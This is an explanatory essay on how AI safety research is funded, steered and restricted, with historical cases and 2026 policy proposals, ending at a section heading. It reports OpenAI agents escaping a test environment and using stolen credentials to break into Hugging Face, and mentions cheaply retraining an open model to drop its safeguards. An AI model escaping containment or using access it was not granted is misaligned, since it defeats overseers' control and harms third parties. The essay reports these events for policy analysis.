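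Computing power is another barrier. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas less than a decade ago a language model needed only a handful of chips. Chesterman and Loy argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that universities now struggle to reproduce or contest results about the leading models. Universities can still do a lot with open models, whose weights anyone can download, so the barrier matters most for findings that may hold only for the newest systems.

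David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. But some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

A company that controls the data can also influence how strictly researchers test for harm. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Meta, Facebook's owner. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10% of the time. When Meta worked with academics on the 2020 American election, the team corrected more strictly for the number of things it was testing. People who stayed off the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. After correction, that result scored 7.6%, so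 the team did not count it as significant, though it would have passed the looser test. The stricter method is better, and teams can innocently choose different methods. But a company could use strict tests for harms and lenient ones for benefits, and nobody outside can rerun the analysis.

Companies sometimes give outside evaluators access. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. That would be a big improvement, but a company can withdraw access it has granted voluntarily.

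Strauss and colleagues would prefer a legal duty to share data. Verified academics would get samples of usage data, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. In return, companies would get some protection from lawsuits, as banks do when they report suspicious payments. Without such protection, a company has good reason not to collect evidence that could be used against it in court.

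### Training and jobs

Most people enter AI safety research through a few training programmes. Applications to the best known, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), rose about twentyfold in three years, and the publication Transformer reports that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS pairs beginners with experienced mentors, so the choice of mentors strongly influences which problems new researchers work on. Much of the funding for this training comes from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money.

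Companies then hire many of the graduates. A computer science doctoral student earns roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. People also move between companies, evaluators, donors and government, which spreads expertise but makes it risky to annoy any of them. One former OpenAI employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," the former employee said. This is one anonymous account, but steering of this kind would not show up in published work, because researchers would never start the projects.

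It is hard to find the cause of a research fashion, as the popularity of *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out a model's internal mechanisms in detail, shows. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics in the area, joked about its attractions: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm misguided and blames Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers.

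The figures fit only part of this explanation. The 2026 history found 657 interpretability papers in 2025, up from 69 in 2021, but only about $1 million in grants specifically for the subject. So grants don't seem to have driven the growth, unless the money came from general grants that the history could not assign to a topic. Anthropic could still have driven it by hiring people, publishing striking results and making the subject prestigious. Students may also have chosen interpretability because they could study open models without anyone's permission.

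### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Wang had helped lead work on *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

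OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that there was a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

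Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in posts online and in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, policies for the investigation were still developing as he worked, and he tried to follow them.

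Wang said she heard that she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He said senior colleagues knew about this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three denied leaking a story about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

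Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which account is right. Both may be partly true, since the three could have broken written rules while following what they took to be normal practice. To judge, an outsider would need to see the policies in force at the time and the evidence from the investigation, and to know whether OpenAI had dismissed people in other departments for similar breaches. If it routinely tolerated such breaches elsewhere, the researchers' explanation would become much more likely.

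The dismissals can affect research whichever account of them is right. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breaches and decided the penalty, and it holds most of the evidence. An employee who has to talk to an outside evaluator now has a reason to say less. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without conceding anything about the dismissals.

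### What company papers cover and omit

To see what companies choose to study, Strauss and colleagues gathered generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. If an institution supplied half of a paper's authors, they credited it with half a paper.

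The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words about risks that arise once a product is in use. The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, gives the companies' share of the papers on each topic.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Company share |
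|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 13% |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 24% |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 | 27% |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 32% |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 46% |

Companies neglect some topics. They wrote few papers on misinformation and many on factual errors, as we would expect if they mostly study faults that bother their customers. Universities wrote more about medicine, but their medical schools could explain much of that gap. Flattery and persuasion made up almost as small a share of universities' papers as of companies' papers. No paper from either group covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

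In the study, these topics make up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, but those are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Companies devoted slightly more of their output to safety and reliability overall, 16% against 12% for universities. The study's keyword searches also miss papers that use other words. It excluded the safety reports that companies publish with new models, and it could not count research that companies did not publish.

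Topics can also be neglected because they are hard to study. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, and interviewed 17. Participants broadly agreed that studies of real people were valuable, but said they lacked the time, money and volunteers to do them. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less. Most participants were found through one conference, so the sample may not be typical. Still, the findings suggest academics would leave some of the same gaps even if companies had no influence over them.

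### Citations, co-authors and changing topics

Companies could also steer a field by producing work that other researchers build on. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked at about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and used the acknowledgements to identify their funders. Between 2018 and 2022, the median industry-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. They also describe industry-funded research as insular, although it cited other industry-funded papers only two percentage points more than the rest of the field did, and the equivalent gaps were larger for papers with public funding and papers with no funding.

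Two of their other figures are misleading. They report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% of those with other funding. But they set a separate threshold for each group, at the largest number n for which n papers had at least n citations each. An industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper in the much larger second group needed 893. They also write that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correlation they found, 0.133, implies less than 2%.

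The medians still show a real gap. It could mean that company funding attracts attention, or that companies choose good researchers and release tools that other researchers have to cite. The study covers all of AI and stops in 2022, so it is weak evidence about safety research today.

Co-authorship shows more directly whether researchers form separate camps. Roytburg and Miller found a divide between AI safety and AI ethics, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. Most of this concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, since the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers were within five steps of each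 other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The study has no data on funding, so it cannot show whether donors or companies keep the fields apart.

The 2026 history follows 18 research directions from 2005 to mid-2026. Philosophy and strategy made up 67% of the events it lists before 2014 (six of only nine) and 6% after 2023, while technical research grew to about 60%. The compiler searched recent years more thoroughly, so the totals partly reflect search effort.

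The history's most useful finding is that funding and papers often appear years apart. Interpretability papers multiplied with little dedicated funding. Research on evaluating models had no dedicated grants on record before 2024 and about $97 million soon afterwards, mostly from new government institutes. Some of that increase is due to classification, since the history counts Canada's entire institute as evaluation research. But if donors simply told researchers what to study, funding should usually come before the papers, and it often doesn't.

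### In defence of the companies and donors

Companies see many dangers first because they have the newest models. Korbak and his colleagues make this point even though they have as much reason as anyone to be angry with OpenAI. They want OpenAI's safety staff to have more freedom to work with outsiders, and do not suggest that outsiders could replace the staff. A rule that moved safety research out of companies would separate many skilled researchers from the systems they most need to study.

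The donors also have a good defence, which is that without their money the field would probably have been smaller and no more independent. Until quite recently, most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", as Krueger puts it, and American government funders still have little interest in it. Open Philanthropy was spending over $1 million a year on technical safety research by 2015 and over $40 million by 2017, though $30 million of the later figure was a single grant to OpenAI. This justifies how Open Philanthropy became dominant, but it is a weaker reason for it to stay dominant now that governments and other donors are willing to pay.

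Researchers may also agree because they have seen the same evidence. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research. According to the 2026 history, the number of papers on this and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice throughout the industry. Rival companies and academics who take no money from them all adopted the method because it made models more useful, so their agreement can be explained without donor influence.

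People do not always tell funders what they want to hear. The magazine Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, yet it published a long criticism of the community that Coefficient Giving funds. That is a good sign, but a magazine may find it easier to criticise its funder in general terms than a research group would to report that the funder's favourite project has failed.

### Telling agreement from dependence

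If researchers agree because of the evidence, those with different funders should reach similar conclusions. But a company can produce agreement without persuading anyone, through the industrial selection that Holman and Bruner described, and a funder can spread the same error among the researchers it supports. It is therefore best to compare researchers who use the same methods on the same question but depend on different people for money and access. If only those who depend on a company find its safeguards adequate, their agreement probably doesn't come from the evidence.

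The order of events also helps show why researchers leave a line of work. Google DeepMind has recently pulled back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. University groups that do the same are responding to evidence if they first repeat the experiments that disappointed DeepMind, but following its lead if they leave before anyone has checked those results.

FTX's collapse allows a rarer kind of test, because its grantees lost their funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. Someone could compare their proposals to FTX with those to their next funder. A sudden shift towards the new funder's interests would suggest that their choice of topics depends on who funds them, particularly if researchers who kept their funding did not change topics at the same time.

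A donor could test how much its funding steers research by choosing some of its grantees by lottery and giving them three years of money with no conditions and no prospect of renewal. It could then see whether they changed topics more than its other grantees did. With only a few dozen winners, the experiment would detect only a large effect, but the donor's critics expect a large one.

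## Restricting research and its publication

When a funder turns down a project, the researcher can look for money elsewhere, but a government ban stops everyone, including people who might have shown that the government was wrong. A ban therefore needs a stronger justification than a funding decision, which can rest on other work being more useful. Supporters of a ban need to show that the research could seriously harm people who never agreed to the risk, and that a ban would prevent that harm.

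Restricting publication is harder to justify in one respect, because the knowledge already exists and somebody else may find it again.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten groups have each found the same dangerous result, such as a way to make a virus spread more easily, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one publishes, even though none of them is careless.

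*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem, which also affects donors who can each fund a harmful project alone. In the paper's model, everyone wants what is best for the world, but each person estimates the value of an action with some error and acts if the estimate is positive. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

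Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which people are less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They can discuss the decision with others who could take the same action, treat the others' restraint as evidence, or defer to a body that decides for everyone. This advice is awkward for a field that benefits from disagreement. A group of researchers who make independent errors explores more approaches, but it is also more likely to include someone who publishes something that should have been withheld.

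A single censor makes the opposite error. Suppose the ten groups have a useful result instead, one that would help people defend themselves, and that anyone who looks at it has a 30% chance of wrongly thinking it too dangerous to publish. If a censor is no better or worse at judging than the groups are, four possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous result comes out | Chance that a useful result stays secret |
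|---|---|---|
| Any group may publish | 40% | Almost none |
| Two groups must agree to publish | 9% | Almost none |
| One censor decides | 5% | 30% |
| Any group may veto publication | Almost none | 97% |

The second rule, which requires one other opinion, removes most of the danger and loses almost no knowledge. But this advantage depends on ten groups having the result. If only two groups have it, requiring both to agree would keep a useful result secret about half the time.

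Real censors may judge better than the groups, because they have seen secret intelligence about who is planning an attack. But they also have a reason to be too strict, since people will blame them for an attack that used a published method, while hardly anyone will notice a defence never built because they kept a weakness secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the paper, defends people who act without society's consent. The reply is right that the curse is only half of the problem, since whistleblowers and unpopular scientists are unilateralists too. Whether unilateralists do more good than harm depends on how bad the worst mistake could be, and the harm from a published recipe for a pandemic virus could outweigh the good from a great many useful papers.

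### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a much easier way to combine DNA from different species, so many more laboratories could soon do such work.

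In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from carrying on, signed the letter. The signers could not enforce this moratorium, but scientists seem to have observed it.

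About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that depended on the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments at all. The NIH turned these precautions into guidelines in June 1976 and could withdraw money from anyone who broke them. In 1977 the journal *Science* reported that a San Francisco team working on insulin had used a piece of DNA before the NIH had certified it. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as experience suggested the work was safer than people had feared.

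The scientists at Asilomar regulated themselves, and people living near the laboratories had little say. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some of this work at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976 while a panel of residents studied the risks. The panel let the research go ahead with a few extra precautions, which suggests that outsiders can judge such questions sensibly if they have time to learn about them.

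Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves for a few months, but the danger turned out to be small, so it is weak evidence that restraint prevents disasters. Berg doubted that others could easily repeat Asilomar. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the scientists of 1975 mostly worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies.

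### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This was *gain-of-function* research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. To help prevent a human pandemic, the teams wanted to know whether the virus could start one and which mutations to watch for in birds. Critics thought the research could itself lead to a pandemic, through an accident or terrorism.

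An American advisory board recommended in December 2011 that the journals leave out the details, but officials had no workable way to send them only to the health agencies and scientists who needed them. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day research pause that ended up lasting about a year. In March, the board looked at revised papers and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* and *Science* published them within a few months.

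In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. It reviewed only a handful. Critics thought its definition of the riskiest research was too narrow, while many virologists thought the pause had delayed useful work for no clear gain in safety.

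President Trump signed a stricter order in May 2025. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until the White House wrote a new policy. Anyone who broke the rules could lose federal grants for up to five years. By July, according to *Science*, the NIH had suspended dozens of studies, some of them on tuberculosis. The White House missed its early September 2025 deadline for replacing the old policy, so the suspension was still in force at the start of 2026, with no settled rules for ending it.

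The funding rules also have a gap that Asilomar's moratorium did not have, at least in principle. They bind only people who take American government money, so a company or a foreign laboratory with its own funds can continue the research.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to send coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to avoid this, called *public-key cryptography*. Anyone can encode a message with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. This worried the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose job included reading foreign governments' messages.

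In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the professional society that published much of this research. He warned that publishing it or discussing it at an international conference might break the laws on exporting weapons. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer was willing to defend Hellman but less sure that the university could protect his students, so Hellman presented their work for them at a conference that October. Nobody prosecuted him. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, was trying to patent. It withdrew the order after protests.

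The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publishing them. Many did, and the agency seldom asked for changes. The arrangement failed in 1989, when the NSA objected to a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. His employer, Xerox, agreed not to publish it, but a copy reached the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one person could publish what others had agreed to withhold. Most people now think Gilmore was right to post it.

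The government kept controls on the export of strong encryption until 2000, when it dropped most of them. By then, public-key cryptography was protecting online payments. Publication had also made it safer. Merkle and Hellman published one public-key system in 1978, and Adi Shamir broke it four years later, before many people relied on it.

Mathematicians in British intelligence had discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography by 1974, but these were kept secret until 1997. The secrecy did not stop Diffie and Hellman from finding the same ideas, and nobody outside government benefited from the earlier discovery.

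A similar choice arose in November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its AI model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but that it alarmed cryptographers enough for them to form an emergency review group. Disclosure looks right here because the standards are supposed to protect people for decades, and engineers need to hear about a weakness while they can still change their plans. Another company's model might also have found the attack anyway. If the attack had needed little computing power, it would have been better to warn the people responsible for the standards first and publish the details later.

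### What made restraint hold

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function research | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | Few laboratories at first | Laboratories with special equipment | Anyone good at mathematics |
| How visible it was | Mostly visible through grants and papers | Partly visible | Almost invisible |
| Who made the rules | Leading researchers, then their funder | Expert boards and the White House | An intelligence agency |
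| What openness offered | New medicines, once precautions were in place | Disputed | Secure communication for everyone |

Researchers were most consistent in observing restrictions on recombinant DNA work. Few laboratories did this work, most of them needed the NIH's money, and the people who wrote the rules had accepted them for their own research. The moratorium was also short, and scientists could see how it might end.

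Cryptographers, by contrast, needed only pencil, paper and a computer, and they had good reason to distrust an agency that wanted to read the messages they were trying to protect. The agency might have believed that secrecy served the country, but it could not show them its evidence without revealing secrets.

The virus dispute falls in between. The work requires a well-equipped laboratory, which should make restraint easier, but the sides never agreed on how much the research would help. The rules also changed with each administration, so researchers had little reason to trust them.

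In AI, whether restriction is feasible depends on what a government wants to restrict. Training one of the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and which only a few companies can afford, so restricting it looks feasible, at least within one country. Mathematical ideas for making models more efficient are harder to restrict, like cryptography, because a small group can discover them and then publish them in an afternoon. A model's weights are easier to restrict before release, while one company holds them, because nobody can take them back afterwards.

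### Open models

The case for releasing model weights starts from the concern that restricting them concentrates power. In 2023 Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay against proposals to license the development of powerful models. He compared a general-purpose model to a pen or a computer, whose maker cannot ensure that everyone uses it harmlessly. He argued that a government can regulate uses, such as medical diagnosis, but if it tries to make models safe by controlling who may build or hold them, a few companies and the government itself will keep the full version and offer everybody else whatever limited service they choose. Howard thought this concentration of power might be more dangerous than the misuse the controls were meant to prevent. He also thought that society has far more defenders than attackers.

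Open models also matter for safety research, because an outsider who has downloaded the weights can publish an unwelcome result without losing access. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration encouraged open models for similar reasons, as well as for their commercial benefits and because it wanted other countries to build on American technology.

Those who want restrictions reply that a released model's safeguards are easy to remove. In 2023, for less than $200, researchers retrained one of Meta's released models to answer harmful requests. Whether Howard's point about defenders holds also depends on the danger. A bank can use an AI model to find holes in its software and fix them within days, but a city can't develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly, even if nearly everyone in it is a defender.

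Better methods may weaken this objection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from a small model's training data. The model still performed normally on other subjects and was much harder to retrain for harmful purposes. But it could use dangerous information supplied in a request, so the method would hinder a determined attacker with the right textbook less than the retraining results suggest. It is also unclear whether the method would work for cyberattacks, since writing secure software involves knowing how software fails.

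The debate in 2026 was partly about whether openness really spreads power. In *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, Kahn (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks open models only partly solve the problem, because people still need computing power to train and run them. This is true of the largest models, but less so of the small ones that companies adapt for particular jobs. David Sacks, an investor who used to be President Trump's AI adviser, says these small models compete with closed ones on price and speed, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Neither man is a neutral judge, since Amodei's company sells access to closed models and Sacks invests in technology companies.

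The gap between open models and the best closed ones matters more than either man's interests. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were about three months behind on average. If a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, defenders can expect about that long before anyone can download something similar. That is long enough to repair many computer systems but not to replace an encryption standard. VandeHei and Allen report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release at all. If the staff are right, the abilities that worry them could appear in open models fairly soon, and a rule that covered only the leading companies would give defenders a limited amount of time.

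This favours delaying the first model that could help a novice cause mass deaths, but releasing models whose abilities others already offer, since withholding one more protects hardly anybody. A developer who is unsure which kind it has could seek a second opinion before release from a group that does not depend on it for money. The example of the ten groups suggests that this would be a small burden.

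### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for something less drastic than a ban. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. IFP, a Washington think tank, counted more than 1,300 employee signatures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines *pacing* as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of ability.

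The signatories were mainly worried that AI would take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* found good evidence of rapid progress towards automating this research, but less clear evidence of how much faster AI would then improve or how severe the risks would be. It still supported some preparation, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce badly designed bans. IFP's recommendations include using America's talks with China to work out how each country could check what the other was doing. Preparing in this way does not commit anyone to slowing down, and it is easy to defend because little is lost if the danger turns out to be small.

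*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, calling in September for slower improvement in what models can do so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess a model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally, let government or licensed testers examine it, and give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The government could block both releases and training inside a company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

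A power to block training is a power to forbid an experiment. Another of his proposals would also forbid some experiments, by imposing a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

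Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time each measure would gain, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, for every company | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks |
| One six-week delay to training | 2 or 3 days |

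The last figure is for dangerous abilities in general, and Lifland thinks it slightly too low. All three are middle estimates from a wide range, and the first rests on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, the order of the measures makes sense, because a company that delays one training run can continue its research in the meantime, whereas a waiting period slows every later step. Lifland supports most of Amodei's plan but thinks that making the risks very small will take years and an agreement with China. On Lifland's figures, the plan gives safety researchers a little more time, but far less than the years they may need.

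The plan would be harder to enforce than a limit on data centres, which outsiders can see. Outside evaluators would have to check which models engineers had consulted, and that isn't visible from outside. They would also have to decide which uses to forbid. Amodei's waiting period would cover work that increases a model's abilities, but not safety research. A company could describe much of its ordinary development as safety work, just as grant applicants can.

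Lifland also expects disputes over which models to block, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the risk, but would still rather have a government decide than companies. That seems right in principle, since the people bearing the risk can at least vote for a government. Government control is less reassuring while the American government's own testing centre, CAISI, is so small and unsettled.

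### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but businesses that build many small, specialised models can't.

Fixed costs do favour large firms. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. Kahn reported in August that Anthropic was heading for $65 billion in annual revenue, of which $10 million is about 0.015%. A company with revenue of $500 million would pay 2%, and one with revenue of $5 million would have to close.

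Whether a law would have this effect depends on whom it covers. When Sacks brought a similar charge in August, Kahn reports, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller rivals. Many of the rules it supported exempted firms with low revenue or low spending on training. Lawfare notes that such bills apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, but that startups say they would still face extra costs. They could be right, for example if their customers or investors start to expect the same audits. The exemptions are therefore only partial evidence against the charge.

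Sacks's better point is about a proposed threshold based on computing power. EconoTimes reports that the cutoff under discussion is 10²⁵ operations, while the leading models take about 10²⁷. A threshold a hundred times lower would cover firms nowhere near the frontier. If Anthropic insisted on it without an exemption for small companies, that would support Sacks. A simple remedy would be to cover only models near the frontier, or only companies that pass both a computing and a revenue threshold.

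On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill points to a different kind of capture. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would need a federal court's permission.

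Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, so they might compete to offer companies the least troublesome audit. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of allowing the model. The draft would also override some state laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks. Hashim considered its security provisions better than the FRONTIER Act's.

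None of this would do much to keep startups out, because weak rules are cheap to follow. If the draft shows capture, it is the corrosive kind, which weakens rules. Sacks and the safety advocates are therefore making nearly opposite accusations, and they are unlikely to both be right about the same bill.

Anthropic has an innocent explanation for at least part of the draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the company was putting its existing policy ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices, and that it wanted more than the draft contained. Cimino also said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that Anthropic would revise it. Anthropic had already said in its public framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that any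 override of state law should be "surgical". Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from a hostile administration. A company could reasonably fear that officials would use a broad blocking power to punish it. The court procedure would guard against that, but it would also make a dangerous model harder to stop.

The November plan goes further than the October draft. Testers would need a licence, and the government would use an administrative process to decide whether to block a model. Amodei may have changed his mind, on his own or in response to the criticism, or the essay may be more ambitious than what the company's lobbyists ask for in private. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that a company winning the race should not set its pace, even if the company's leader is sincere. That is a good reason for Congress to write the law itself, with advice from people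 who don't work for any AI company, but not for rejecting a rule that would be sensible whoever had proposed it.

Sacks has interests too. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he prefers that companies slow down voluntarily and face product liability instead of an approval system. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents without a licensing system, but it works badly for a catastrophe, because victims can sue only afterwards and no company could pay for the deaths of millions of people.

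Sacks would above all need evidence of intent to meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Internal Anthropic messages about shutting out rivals would be strong evidence, as would Anthropic lobbying against exemptions it supports in public. The charge would look much weaker if Anthropic backed rules that cost it and its largest competitors a lot while exempting small firms.

According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill despite a cool response from the White House. Legislators will then have to decide who licenses the evaluators, how large a company must be before the law applies, and whether officials need a court's permission to stop a training run. Anthropic's lobbyists will have to take a position on each question, and anyone can compare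 those positions with the October draft and the November essay.

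## Proposals for a single AI project or international laboratory

Under a licensing law, several companies would still train frontier models and choose their own ways of making them safe. Some people would rather give part of this work to a single institution, which they usually call a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. People use both names for institutions that would work very differently.

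### Laboratory, project or monopoly

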